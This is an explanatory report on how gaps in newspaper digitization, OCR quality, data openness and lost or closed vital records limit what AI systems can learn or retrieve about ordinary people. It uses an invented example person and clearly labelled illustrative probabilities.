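# Uneven archive digitization and what AI systems know about ordinary people

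## How does a trace of an ordinary life reach an AI system?

Libraries, archives and family-history companies have spent more than two decades scanning historical records and putting them online. The British Newspaper Archive, a commercial website that draws on the British Library's collection, reached 100 million pages in February 2026 (O'Halloran, 2026, *The British Newspaper Archive reaches 100 million pages*), but most of the library's newspapers still have no digital copy on the site. Some towns, decades and social groups appear often among the scans and others hardly at all. AI systems that answer questions about the past inherit this unevenness because they depend on text that someone has already digitized.

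Uneven digitization matters most for ordinary people, meaning those with no encyclopedia entry or wide press coverage, who appear mainly in local and administrative records. That describes nearly everyone who has ever lived. So many documents mention a prime minister that an AI system can miss most of them and still give a decent account. But if someone appears in only one or two documents, a single missing page can remove everything the system could have learned about them.

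Ellen Marsh, an invented example, was a laundress in a small town. When she died in 1912, the town's weekly newspaper ran a single notice of about forty words, which gave her age, her street and the name of a surviving sister. A descendant of that sister now asks an AI chatbot who Ellen was. For the chatbot to answer from the notice, an editor must have printed it, somebody must have kept a copy, and a library or company must have scanned that copy. Software must then have turned the scan into text with Ellen's name intact, and whoever holds the text must have let AI developers or search tools use it. Finally, a model must either have learned the notice during training or find it when the descendant asks.

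Ellen's death would normally also appear in vital records, the official or church records of births, baptisms, marriages, deaths and burials. The obstacles to a register entry reaching an AI system are much the same, except that the entry is often in a clerk's handwriting instead of print. But a register records only a fixed set of details, and the newspaper may be the only place where anyone wrote down anything else about Ellen.

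Historians worried about such losses long before chatbots existed. Archivists call them archival silences, which the Society of American Archivists defines as gaps in the historical record caused by missing or distorted documentation, whether intentional or not. In *Silencing the past*, first published in 1995, Trouillot (2015) names four moments when silences enter history: when people make sources, assemble archives, retrieve facts to build a narrative, and decide afterwards what was significant. Trouillot adds that silences differ and call for different remedies, as they do in Ellen's case. If a copy of the weekly sits unscanned in a basement, paying to scan it will fix the problem, but scanning won't help if the editor never printed anything about her. The word "silence" can also be too mild. *Archival Silences*, a collection of studies from twelve countries, questions whether it suits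 cases of destruction and concealment.

A coverage gap consists of records that exist, or once existed, but that a given AI system cannot search and did not learn from. A notice that was never printed is an archival silence rather than a coverage gap, because there was never a record to cover.

### Printing, survival and scanning

The editor first had to decide that Ellen was worth forty words. Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whose news?*, their study of the British press, that Victorian newspapers had strong commercial reasons to reflect the outlook of people with property. Few newspapers addressed working-class readers specifically, although the working classes made up most of the population.

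Then a copy had to survive, and people usually threw a newspaper away after reading it or used it for something else, such as lighting a stove. The scale of this loss is hard to see from library catalogues, which list only what institutions hold. Trott (2022), in *Documenting Lost African-American Newspapers*, searched nineteenth-century press directories, bibliographies and other newspapers for any mention of a Black newspaper in Tennessee and found 206 titles. The national directory listed 99, most of them as single or scattered issues. The *Memphis Free Speech and Headlight*, the paper of the anti-lynching journalist Ida B. Wells, has no known surviving issue. Where only scattered issues survive, they are unlikely to include the particular week that somebody like Ellen needs.

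Many traces are lost at the next step, scanning. Beelen and colleagues estimate that about 20% of British newspaper titles had a digital version by 2021. They counted titles rather than issues, so a newspaper can count as digitized even if the issue with Ellen's notice is missing. According to *Accessing Newspaper Data in the UK*, a guide for researchers, scanning projects tended to pass over newspapers that the British Library had never microfilmed, so earlier microfilming priorities still shape what is online. If a librarian in the 1970s chose not to microfilm the short-lived weekly that printed Ellen's notice, that choice could be why the notice is not online today.

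### Turning the picture into text

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the scanned image of a page into text. Old newspapers are unusually hard for it because of their narrow columns, decorative type and worn ink. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) explain in *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* that for many collections the resulting text is so poor that it is useful only for loose and unreliable keyword searches to locate page images.

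A real notice from two years before Ellen's imaginary death shows how transcription errors can hide a family from a search. On December 28, 1910, *The Evening Union* of Springfield, Massachusetts, reported the funeral of Mrs. Eva M. Hannan, held at the home of her sister-in-law, Mrs. Clifford Prevost. Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* prints two machine transcriptions of the notice side by side. The older one turns "Clifford Prevost" into "Clifford a eyo" and breaks off before the burial. The newer one gets the surname right and includes the burial in a family lot at Hazardville, Connecticut. A search for the Prevost family in the older text would have missed the notice. A search for the sister-in-law by her own first name would miss it even in the newer text, because the newspaper gave only her husband's.

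The newer transcription came from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. Such models can fill in letters that the scan has lost. Cargnelutti and colleagues show one restoring a damaged advertisement for storage rooms, and warn that the same mechanism can cause errors. Names are especially vulnerable to these errors. The wording of an advertisement is fairly predictable from its context, but nothing in a death notice makes "Marsh" likelier than "Walsh", and a wrong surname in clean type looks as trustworthy as a right one. Software can also get every letter right but scramble the order of the columns, which could give Ellen the age of the man in the next column. Beyene and Dancy (2026) stress this failure in *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* because the usual accuracy scores do not capture it.

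### Digitized, searchable and open

"Digitized," "searchable" and "open" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A page is digitized when somebody has scanned it as an image. It is searchable when software or a human indexer has produced text or a list of names that a query can match. It is open, in the sense that matters for AI, when developers and search tools are allowed to use the text.

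The British Newspaper Archive is digitized, searchable, and fairly accessible to human readers. O'Halloran notes that some pages are free to view, others require registration, and registered readers can see everything for free in the British Library's reading rooms. This access does not give developers the underlying text. To get the text in bulk, Living with Machines, a British research project, had to negotiate with the archive's owner, Findmypast. *Accessing Newspaper Data in the UK* describes the terms, which included secure storage and deletion after two years.

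Other collections are fully open. Living with Machines' *Over half of a million pages of historical newspapers now openly available* announces one such release, from the same project. In 2026, Boston Public Library and Harvard Law School Library released a larger collection, with text from 1,473,635 out-of-copyright newspaper pages published between 1795 and 1930. If Ellen had lived in Massachusetts and her weekly had been among the titles they processed, any developer would now be free to use her notice.

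### Learning the notice or looking it up

An AI system can use an open text in two ways. The first is through stored knowledge, which is what a model can recall from training without looking anything up. The language model Talkie, for example, was trained only on English text from before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) puts that text at 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Ellen's forty words would come to perhaps fifty tokens, or one part in five billion. Models recall facts that recur in their training text far more reliably than facts that appear only once.

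The developers must also have chosen the right text. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) criticizes Talkie's makers for relying on material that was easy to find and ready to use, and argues more generally that models "cannot represent perspectives or facts outside of the dataset". That seems too strong as a general rule, since a model can infer a fair amount about how laundresses lived in 1912 from other sources, but it is correct about Ellen's age or her sister's name.

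The second way is retrieval, in which a system looks up documents when asked a question and answers from them. *Lighthouse* (2026), for instance, presents an assistant that takes questions in everyday language about archival collections from the American civil rights movement. A single notice can be enough, but the search has to include the right collection and the question has to match the page. Molly Hardy, a newspaper specialist quoted by Harvard Law School, advises researchers to learn a period's vocabulary before trusting a keyword search. If the weekly called Ellen "Mrs. Thos. Marsh", a search for "Ellen Marsh" may return nothing.

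When both routes fail, the honest answer is that the system found no record of her. The model may instead produce a hallucination, a false statement that it presents as fact, such as that Ellen Marsh was born in 1850, had four children and was buried at St Mary's. The descendant could not tell from the form of that answer that it has no source.

### What the losses multiply to

Suppose that a newspaper did print Ellen's notice. Suppose also that the chance of a copy surviving is 0.8, that the chance of someone having scanned a surviving copy is 0.2, that OCR gets her name right with a chance of 0.8, and that the resulting text is open with a chance of 0.3. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Multiplied together they give

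0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0384,

or about 0.04. Out of a thousand such notices, 800 survive, 160 of those reach a scanner, 128 have the name right, and about 38 are open. That is still only the number that a model could learn or find, and some of the 38 will fail at that last step too.

Under these figures, perfect OCR would raise the 38 to 48, doubling the scanning rate would raise it to 77, and opening every transcribed page would raise it to 128. Better transcription helps least because it can only improve scanned pages, and OCR already gets most names on those pages right.

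If a mayor appears in a hundred notices, and each has the same 0.0384 chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0384)¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. Ellen, with only one notice, has a chance of about 4%. She belongs to what researchers call the long tail, the many people, places and facts that each appear rarely in the data, and the same losses remove most of the people in it.

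Both calculations wrongly assume that the losses are independent. Poor papers tend to fail at several steps. Beelen and colleagues compared the vocabulary of newspapers that cost a penny or less with that of more expensive ones. Among the words most characteristic of the cheap papers, 38% were probably OCR errors, against less than 1% for the expensive papers. These figures are not error rates for the whole text, since they cover only the distinctive words. Cheap paper and ink may be the reason for the difference. The same researchers found that titles were less likely to have a digital version if the old press directories recorded little more than their names. Beyene and Dancy describe a similar accumulation of losses for Black newspapers in the United States, where poverty and persecution reduced what survived and the usual OCR systems read the surviving copies poorly. Disadvantages do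 not always accumulate in this way. Beelen and colleagues found no overall shortage of radical and labour papers among the scans, relative to their share of all titles.

A second set of invented figures shows how dependence between the steps changes the result. Half of all newspapers are prosperous and half are poor, and the unweighted average of the two groups' rates at each step equals the figure used above.

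| Step | Single rate for all papers | Prosperous paper | Poor paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy survives | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Someone scans it | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| OCR gets the name right | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| The text is open | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All four | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.013 |

The average chance across both groups rises slightly, to 0.047, because papers with one advantage tend to have the others. The chance for a notice in a poor paper falls to 0.013, about a third of the first estimate. A small-town weekly that reported the death of a laundress was more likely to be poor than prosperous, so the average overstates Ellen's chances.

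## Which local newspapers have been digitized, and which have not?

To work out what share of a country's newspapers is online, researchers need a list of what publishers printed, which library catalogues can't supply. Victorian Britain has an unusually good one in Charles Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for advertisers that first came out in 1846 and appeared every year from 1856. Its entries usually gave a newspaper's place of publication, price and claimed political allegiance.

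Beelen and colleagues compared the British Newspaper Archive with these directories. They call this method an environmental scan, which means checking a digitized collection against a list from the period of everything publishers were putting out. Living with Machines' *Digitising newspapers press directories to understand the landscape of historical newspapers* describes how the project prepared the directories. Ordinary OCR software read them badly, so the project adapted its own models to separate the columns and pick out each entry, then corrected the results by hand as far as it could. The researchers matched the entries to the roughly 1,600 titles the archive held in 2021.

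The estimate that about 20% of British titles had a digital version comes from this comparison and is a share of what publishers printed. According to the same article, the archive's 92 million pages in 2025 amounted to less than 20% of the newspapers held at the British Library. That figure is similar, but it is a share of what one library kept.

The share of titles that have been digitized falls almost continuously from about 1860. Publishers launched many newspapers during the 1860s and 1870s, and scanning has not kept up. After 1900 the number of scanned titles drops faster than the number of titles in print. Beelen and colleagues suggest that tighter copyright restrictions may explain this. On these figures, a notice from 1912, like the one for the imaginary Ellen Marsh, is less likely to be in a scanned title than one from 1855.

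A smaller share of newspaper titles is online for London than for the provinces, which here include Scotland and Wales. This doesn't mean London is hard to research, because a count of titles gives a trade weekly that folded after a year the same weight as a daily that ran for a century. The directories don't record how many issues each title published, so they don't allow a fairer comparison by issue.

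Mitchell's list is also incomplete, and Living with Machines warns that it was especially likely to leave out short-lived newspapers and those supporting votes for women. If most of the missing papers are also unscanned, the true share is below 20%. But the British Newspaper Archive includes several suffragette papers that Mitchell left out, so the omissions don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

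### Which politics the scans favour

Victorian newspapers used about 120 different labels for their politics, and one London daily used five within a few years. Beelen and colleagues grouped the labels into a handful of categories. For almost the whole period, the Liberal share was about ten percentage points higher among the scanned titles than in the directories. Conservative papers were also overrepresented, by a smaller margin. Papers that called themselves Neutral or Independent were underrepresented, generally by around five points.

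Those non-partisan papers made up a third of all titles from 1860 and were the largest group by the 1890s. They may also be useful to family historians. The words that most distinguished Independent papers from other kinds included "death", "father", "woman" and "inhabitants", while the Conservative list included "gentry" and "earl". This is weak evidence, because word counts can't show whether "death" came from notices of local people or from reports of murders. The Liberal list included "miner" and "joiner", so the extra Liberal papers probably help document some working families.

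Whether a collection is skewed depends on what it ought to look like, and the researchers tried three standards. A *proportional* collection has the same political mix as the printed press. An *equal* collection gives every category the same share. A *reweighted* collection is between the two. It follows the printed press but gives small categories a larger share.

They measured the distance from each target with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *p* be the mix of labels in the scanned collection, *q* the target mix, and *m* the average of the two. Then

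JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where KL(p‖m), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all labels of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ). With logarithms in base 2, the result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no label in common.

Suppose, as Beelen and colleagues do, that a scanned collection is 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative, and that the target is an even split. The average of the two is 30% Liberal and 70% Conservative. The first KL term is about 0.168 and the second about 0.126, so the divergence, which is their average, is about 0.147. A collection split 40 to 60 would score only 0.007 against the same target. The measure rises steeply as the skew gets worse, so a moderately imbalanced collection can still have a low score.

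The reweighted target starts from the number of titles in each category, *c*, and replaces it with

c / (N + k × c),

where *N* is the total number of titles and *k* is a penalty that the researcher chooses. Dividing each result by the sum of all of them turns the results into shares. With *k* at zero the target is proportional, and as *k* grows it approaches equality.

A hypothetical press of 1,000 titles shows how much the choice matters. It has 600 Liberal, 380 Conservative and 20 Radical titles, and *k* is 10. A library has scanned a selection that is 61% Liberal and 39% Conservative, with no Radical titles.

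| Target | Liberal | Conservative | Radical | Divergence of the scanned selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reweighted | 47% | 44% | 9% | 0.053 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.198 |

This selection is almost perfect by the proportional standard, although it omits a whole strand of political opinion. Similarly, radical papers in the real archive have no overall shortage by the proportional standard, but they fall short of the reweighted target, and the shortfall grows from the 1870s.

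The choice of target also affects how representative the archive appears over time. Measured proportionally, the archive is less representative for the 1860s, when the press was expanding fastest, and recovers from 1870. Measured against an equal mix of the four main categories, it becomes more balanced across the century, but much of that improvement disappears once Radical papers and those with no stated politics are included. Beelen and colleagues suggest that a reweighted target could guide future scanning. That seems sensible, because a proportional target reproduces the press's neglect of working-class readers and an equal one may require papers that no longer exist. Setting the penalty still involves a judgement about whose papers matter, which statistics can't settle.

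### Figures for other collections

Elsewhere, the total number of newspapers is less certain. The largest free collection in the United States is the Library of Congress website Chronicling America. *Chronicling America as a Large Dataset for Newspaper Research* (Pike, 2026) reports that it held more than 23.7 million pages from over 4,500 titles in April 2026. The library also keeps a directory of American newspapers, including those nobody has scanned. Tanner's blog post *How much newspaper content is digitized?*, from around 2017, noted 154,205 titles on the library's site. That was evidently the directory's total, since far fewer titles have been scanned. Dividing the 4,500 titles in Chronicling America by that total gives about 3%.

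That estimate is too low for the whole country. The directory covers newspapers of every date, while Chronicling America stops at 1963, and states run their own collections. Colorado's collection has more than 7.5 million pages from over 945 titles, according to Bahlenhorst and Peever (2026), who give no total for the newspapers ever published in the state.

The share of Black newspapers that is online is unknown because nobody knows how many titles there were. Trott found that the national directory listed fewer than half of the Black newspapers in Tennessee that appear in other records. Beyene and Dancy count 344 African American titles in Chronicling America, or about 8% of its titles. Howard University's Black Press Archives hold more than 2,000 titles on 2,847 reels of microfilm, and the university aims to put 60% of the collection online. Much of that work was unfinished in late 2025.

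Tanner also covers Trove, the National Library of Australia's free website. At the time, it had pages from over 1,000 of the estimated 7,700 newspapers ever published in Australia, or about 13%. Tanner doubted that anyone could infer a good estimate from those numbers, which are now almost a decade old.

Tanner quotes a 2012 survey by Alastair Dunning of 47 European libraries, only 12 of which had digitized more than a tenth of their newspapers. The National Library of Turkey, which the survey counted as European, had digitized all 845 of its titles. A commenter on Tanner's post reported that the municipal archive of Girona, a Catalan city of about 100,000 people, had scanned roughly 90% of its newspapers, from only 28 titles.

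| Collection | Date | Digitized | Measured against | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Newspaper Archive | 2021 | about 1,600 titles | titles in Mitchell's directories | about 20% |
| Chronicling America | 2026 | over 4,500 titles | titles in the US directory, around 2017 | about 3% |
| Colorado Historic Newspapers Collection | 2026 | over 945 titles | no total given | unknown |
| Howard's Black Press Archives | 2025 | in progress | over 2,000 titles held | goal of 60% |
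| Trove | around 2017 | over 1,000 titles | estimate of titles published | about 13% |
| Spanish library consortium | 2012 | not stated | pages held | 58% |
| National Library of Turkey | 2012 | 845 titles | titles held | 100% |
| Girona municipal archive | around 2017 | 28 titles | newspapers held | about 90% |

The percentages for Turkey and Girona are shares of what an institution owns, and a library that kept few newspapers can digitize all of them more easily than one that kept thousands. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank places. Still, someone whose family lived in Girona is in a very different position from someone whose family lived in a typical English town, and a national average would not show that difference.

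Tanner gives no figures for Africa or Latin America, and Turkey is the closest the list comes to Asia. Tanner guesses that less than 5% of English-language newspaper content worldwide has been digitized, but this guess doesn't cover local papers in languages such as Yoruba, Tamil or Quechua.

### Who chooses

In Britain, curators serving universities have chosen quite different newspapers to digitize than family-history companies have. The first large project, funded by Jisc, which provides digital services to universities, scanned about two million pages between 2004 and 2009. The publisher Gale followed, and then the family-history company Findmypast. Beelen and colleagues put the newspapers in approximate order of digitization and measured the political balance at each stage.

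The early batches favoured first Conservative and then Liberal papers, and largely ignored Neutral ones. The researchers think this was accidental, because curators wanted long-running, "serious" newspapers from different regions, and those tended to have party loyalties. After about the first third of the titles, selection shifted sharply towards Neutral papers as the intended audience changed from academics to people researching local and family history. This commercial phase brought the archive's political mix closer to that of the printed press.

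This doesn't show that companies generally choose newspapers well. They keep their criteria private, and Beelen and colleagues expect those criteria to follow commercial interests. A subscription business has reason to scan papers from towns with many living descendants who will pay to read them, and less reason to scan papers from towns whose families died out, moved abroad or have little money.

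In the United States, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, is the main funder of Chronicling America. Libraries, universities and historical societies apply for awards and choose papers to represent their state's history, geography and notable events, according to the Library of Congress' *About this Collection*. An award usually covers about 100,000 pages over two years, and the University of Delaware's *NEH National Digital Newspaper Program 2026* tells applicants that microfilm is the preferred source. In Nebraska, the state historical society holds most of the film, so the university buys reels from it. As in Britain, a weekly that nobody filmed is at a disadvantage, though Virginia's latest award allows scanning from originals.

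Copyright often keeps newer newspapers offline. The American programme accepts newspapers published between 1690 and 1963. In Dunning's survey, 27 of the 47 libraries had a cutoff date after which they would not put newspapers online, most often 70 years before the present. Only 11 had agreements with rights organizations that let them publish later papers. People who died in the 1970s may therefore be harder to find in these collections than their grandparents.

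Race affected which copies libraries had available to scan. Park and Cordell (2025), in *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language*, note that libraries have preserved papers edited by white people more fully, which makes those papers easier to scan. They also cite the historian Benjamin Fagan, who argued that the selection process for Chronicling America often excluded Black newspapers. Partly because of gaps in the collection, their study of how nineteenth-century papers used the words "slave" and "servant" covers only white-edited papers. They acknowledge that their results describe how white editors wrote about enslaved people.

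### The 2025 grant cuts

On April 2, 2025, the University of Nebraska learned that the federal government had cancelled seven of its NEH grants, including the one for digitizing newspapers. Work stopped at once. An advisory board had already chosen the titles to digitize, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *History on hold*. They included the state's longest-running Swedish-language paper, newspapers from prisoner-of-war camps, and the *Genoa Leader-Times*, which covered a town with a boarding school for Native American children.

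The same cancellations hit projects in other states at different stages. In Illinois, a project to scan 100,000 pages from suburban and southern papers was nearly complete, so less of it was at risk, but the University of Illinois Library was also waiting for a decision on newspapers by or about Native Americans. News From The States reported that Wyoming lost a grant that had paid for nearly 300,000 pages over five years. The Library of Virginia (2025) had received $235,692 to add African American and German-language newspapers, agricultural papers and rural weeklies, and in April 2025 it was looking for other money to continue its work. The cuts mattered more than the page counts suggest, partly because several of these projects were meant to fill known gaps.

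The programme survived. In August 2025 the NEH announced new newspaper awards to institutions in ten states, including Illinois, according to the Library of Congress (2025). On May 7, 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the termination of more than 1,400 humanities grants had been unlawful and unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. She ordered it to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. Even after the ruling, a library that had laid off its scanning staff could therefore lack the money to rehire them.

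The National Endowment for the Humanities made new awards in the summer of 2026. Its *Grant Awards and Offers, July 2026* (2026) lists $324,984 for Alabama's newspapers, and The Ancestor Hunt's *NEH Announces 2026 Awards for Continued Digitization of U.S. Newspapers* (2026) also names Minnesota, Nebraska and South Carolina as recipients. Virginia received one as well, so at least five of the nine states that won awards in 2024 won new ones.

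Funding has resumed, with somewhat different priorities. The Library of Virginia (2026) now has $296,029 to digitize another 100,000 pages, mainly from early American newspapers. The project will also expand existing titles and add one area of the state that has no coverage yet. The announcement includes nothing like the earlier emphasis on African American and German-language papers. *NEH announces $41M in new grants* (Veltman, 2026) describes the whole round of humanities awards as a sign of the Trump administration's focus on subjects such as the country's founding. The 250th anniversary of independence fell that month, so some emphasis on the 1770s was likely under any administration. But a grant pays for a fixed number of pages, so each page from a Revolutionary-era newspaper takes the place of a page from another paper.

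The National Endowment for the Humanities' *National Digital Newspaper Program* planned about ten awards for 2026, worth about $2.5 million in total. At Virginia's new rate of about three dollars a page, that would pay for roughly a million pages, close to what Chronicling America has added each year since September 2022. It grew faster before then, from 15 million pages in May 2019 to 20 million in September 2022, or about 1.5 million a year. Less than a third of the slower period came after the cancellations, so they can't be the main cause of the slowdown.

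### How much of a local paper is local

Page counts overstate how much a collection holds about its own towns, because local newspapers bought much of their news from agencies such as the Associated Press. The agencies sent stories by telegraph, and hundreds of papers could print the same story.

In *Newswire*, Silcock, Arora and colleagues (2024) measured how often American front pages carried wire stories between 1878 and 1977. They transcribed about 138 million articles and trained a model to recognise when two came from the same original, even if an editor had cut one or the OCR had garbled it. About 32 million articles, or 23%, were copies of 2.7 million wire stories. The researchers counted only stories that appeared more than three times, so they missed wire stories that few papers used.

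Front pages carry more national news than the rest of a newspaper. *Southern Newswires* (McRae, 2025) covers every page of the newspapers in a collection from the American South between 1960 and 1975. Of the 57.5 million articles, 9.6 million (about 17%) came from wire services, and these contained only 1.8 million different stories. Counting each wire story once would shrink the collection by about 14%, to 49.7 million articles.

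On these figures, wire copy inflates the totals but makes up a minority of them. The true share of bought-in material was probably higher, because the front-page study left out syndicated columns and serialized fiction, and McRae counted only articles from three agencies. Silcock and colleagues quote the historian Julia Guarneri, who wrote that by the 1910s and 1920s most articles in Americans' local papers had been bought or sold on a national market. That would be a much larger share than 17% or 23%, but neither dataset measures it directly.

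Reprinting also makes some people easier to find than others. Silcock and colleagues linked people named in the wire stories to Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. Dwight Eisenhower appeared in 9,530 different stories, which newspapers printed an average of 33.7 times each. If one newspaper's copy of an Eisenhower story is lost or illegible, a researcher can use another town's copy, as the team did to reconstruct the wire agencies' output. Only 4.6% of the linked mentions were of women, and ordinary people could not appear in this count because they have no Wikidata entry.

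Researchers can widen the difference when they prepare these collections. To isolate wire stories, Silcock and colleagues removed recurring local items such as church timetables and high-school football rosters. That suited their purpose, but they also recommend the resulting dataset for training language models. Although the dataset draws on thousands of small-town newspapers, a model trained on it would learn about Washington and very little about the towns. Developers could instead use American Stories, a related dataset that does not select for wire news and contains more than 438 million article texts from Chronicling America.

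### Scholars cite what they can search

Digitization appears to influence which newspapers scholars use. Ian Milligan's *Illusionary Order* (2013) examined Canadian history dissertations written before and after newspaper databases came online. Citations of the newspapers in those databases rose sharply once students could search them by keyword. Convenience is the most likely explanation, since the newspapers had not become more important to Canadian history in the meantime. This is early evidence from one country, and citation counts can't show whether the dissertations reached different conclusions as a result.

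Dunning and Neudecker observed in *Representation and Absence in Digital Resources* (2014) that users tend to assume they are searching everything in the original archive, and that websites rarely indicate what is missing. Their project, Europeana Newspapers, planned to let people search 18 million pages from across Europe. European libraries had by then digitized at least 130 million pages, so even users who knew that most newspapers were still on paper could overestimate how many of the digitized ones they were searching.

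## Who is missing from vital records and local archives online?

Civil registers include many people whom newspapers ignored. Wherever registration was compulsory, somebody had to report a laundress's death and a clerk had to write it down, even if no newspaper editor thought she was worth a paragraph. Registers still miss some people, and a family-history website returns the same empty page whether the clerk never made an entry, the register burned, the law keeps it closed, or it sits in an archive where nobody has scanned it or indexed it by name.

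What a researcher can do about a missing record, as with a missing newspaper notice, depends on why it is missing. A closed record will usually open on a known date, and an archivist may be willing to look up one that hasn't been scanned. If the register burned, somebody may have copied the entry before the fire. If no clerk ever made an entry, only a different kind of document could supply the information.

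### People whom officials did not record by name

England and Wales began registering births and deaths in 1837, Scotland in 1855 and Ireland in 1864. English parents had no clear legal duty to report a birth until 1875, so the early registers miss some children. In the United States, each state handled its own registration. The federal government began collecting national birth statistics in 1915 from ten states and the District of Columbia, and added other states as their registration became complete enough. Texas was the last to join, in 1933. Someone born on a Texas farm in 1905 might have had no birth certificate until old age, when they needed proof of age to claim a pension.

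Many births still go unrecorded. UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024) puts the share of children under five with a registered birth at 77%, up from 75% in 2019. More than half of the 150 million unregistered children live in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Africanews' *UNICEF says birth registration improving but millions of children remain invisible* (2024). Get Every One in the Picture's *New global data on birth registration* (2024) reports that about 50 million live in Asia and the Pacific. The 77% is an estimate, not a count of register entries, because UNICEF combined surveys, censuses and registers from 173 countries, and some of that data was a decade old. Some of these children will register later, when a school or an employer asks for papers. The rest may be hard for their descendants to trace.

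Officials can also count people without recording who they were. In 1850 and 1860, US census takers listed enslaved people on separate forms under their owners' names. According to Ancestry's *1860 Slave Schedule* (2016), the only personal details were usually age, sex and color, although the same censuses named free African Americans. Nearly four million people were enslaved in 1860. Officials redesigned the forms after the Civil War because the "slave questionnaire" had ended, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *1870 Census*. Most formerly enslaved people first appeared by name in a federal census in 1870.

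Genealogists call this the 1870 brick wall. A research guide from American Ancestors (2024), a genealogical society, suggests asking who enslaved the person and studying state slave laws, which may point to other records. An owner's will, an estate inventory or a bill of sale may give a first name and a price. The name may well be on paper in a county courthouse, but it will be filed under the enslaver's surname, so a search for the family's later surname won't find it.

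### Records that burned

In January 1921 a fire in the Commerce Department building in Washington ruined much of the 1890 US census, and the government later destroyed what was left. The surviving fragments name about 6,200 people, roughly one in ten thousand of a population of nearly 63 million. A girl born in 1881 who died in 1899 lived and died between the surviving federal censuses of 1880 and 1900, and her state may not have registered her birth or death either.

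On June 30, 1922, at the start of the Irish Civil War, fire destroyed the Public Record Office in Dublin and seven centuries of records, including nearly all of the censuses of 1821, 1831, 1841 and 1851. Few of the more than 400 census volumes survived, according to The Irish Times' *Worldwide interest expected as 19th-century Irish census records recovered and put online* (2025).

The Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland, a project based at Trinity College Dublin, is rebuilding the collection from copies and transcripts in more than 100 other archives. By June 2026, it had put 544,000 records and 340 million searchable words online (Trinity College Dublin, *Over half a million historical records now freely available*, 2026). An earlier release contained 60,000 names from the lost censuses (Trinity College Dublin, 2025). Project staff read each name and typed it in by hand. More than eight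 million people lived in Ireland in 1841, so those 60,000 names amount to less than 1% of even one census.

When a record is lost, the names in it survive only if someone had a reason to copy them and did so. After 1908, old people in Ireland could claim a state pension at 70, but most had no birth certificate because they were born before civil registration. Officials looked for them as children in the 1841 and 1851 censuses, and many of the forms recording those searches survive. A pension claim in 1910 may therefore have preserved a record of a labourer's childhood household, while the record of a better-off neighbour who had no need to claim was lost with the census returns.

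The fire also reversed the usual advantage of the established church. More than half of the Protestant Church of Ireland's registers burned, because many parishes had deposited them in the Record Office. Catholic parishes had kept their own registers, so these survived, but they are far from complete. In many poor rural parishes they begin only in the nineteenth century.

### Records that the law keeps closed

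The United States keeps individual census answers closed for 72 years. The 1950 census opened in April 2022 and the 1960 census will open in April 2032. Until then, an American born in the summer of 1950 appears in no open federal census.

Registration offices often set a different period for each kind of event. The periods below are in years.

| Place | Births | Marriages | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
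| Scotland (images online) | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Netherlands | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| New South Wales, Australia | 100 | 50 | 30 |

If a woman was born in 1930, married in 1955 and died in 1990, access to her records depends on where they are held. In New South Wales, her marriage and death records are already open. In the Netherlands, all three records are still closed, and the death record will stay closed until about 2040. In Scotland, the limit applies only to images on the official website. The online index still lists her, and anyone can buy copies of the certificates, so a relative who pays can get details that a program limited to free web pages can't.

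These periods protect living people and eventually end. Until then, they add to the gap that copyright leaves in newspapers from the same decades, so a woman who died in 1975 may be missing from both kinds of source.

### Records that nobody has scanned or indexed

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) holds 13.5 billion pieces of paper. On April 8, 2026, its online catalogue contained 500,406,333 digitized pages, or about 3.7% of that total, according to NARA's *About the National Archives* (2026). The agency had aimed for 500 million pages by fiscal year 2026, and NARA's *FY2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026) restates its commitment to digitize all its paper, film and photographs eventually.

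The percentage is rough because NARA's *Record Group Explorer* estimates the size of each group of records by assuming 2,500 pages per cubic foot. It also understates an ordinary American's chances of appearing online, because every population census old enough to be open to the public is online, and those censuses name far more ordinary people per page than departmental correspondence does.

Comparable percentages for county and town archives are scarce. NARA's figure is a poor substitute because a county archive has far less money and no national census to scan first. The records most likely to go online are those a genealogy company has offered to pay for, usually parish registers.

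Even a large and useful collection can wait decades to be digitized. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds more than 36 million index cards on prisoners of war and interned civilians from the Second World War. It began a major digitization project in 2026 and hopes to open a website for its collections by the end of 2027. Meanwhile, it accepts family requests about those prisoners only once a year, and the next opening is due in January 2027.

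A reader looking for Ellen in a register that is digitized but not searchable has to know the district and approximate date, then look through the images page by page. With an index of names, usually with dates and places, the reader can go straight to the right image. Volunteers, paid typists or handwriting-recognition software can make the index. According to *Our fees*, from The National Archives, the UK government's archive, digitizing paper is costly and normally requires extra cataloguing and transcription to make the records searchable.

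Ireland's Catholic registers show the difference an index makes. In 2015, the National Library of Ireland put images of them online for free, but without a name index. Users who knew an ancestor's parish could browse its registers month by month, but those who knew only a name, such as Bridget Nolan, could do very little. The following year, two companies, Ancestry and Findmypast, released name indexes to the same images, which let Bridget's descendants search for her across the whole country.

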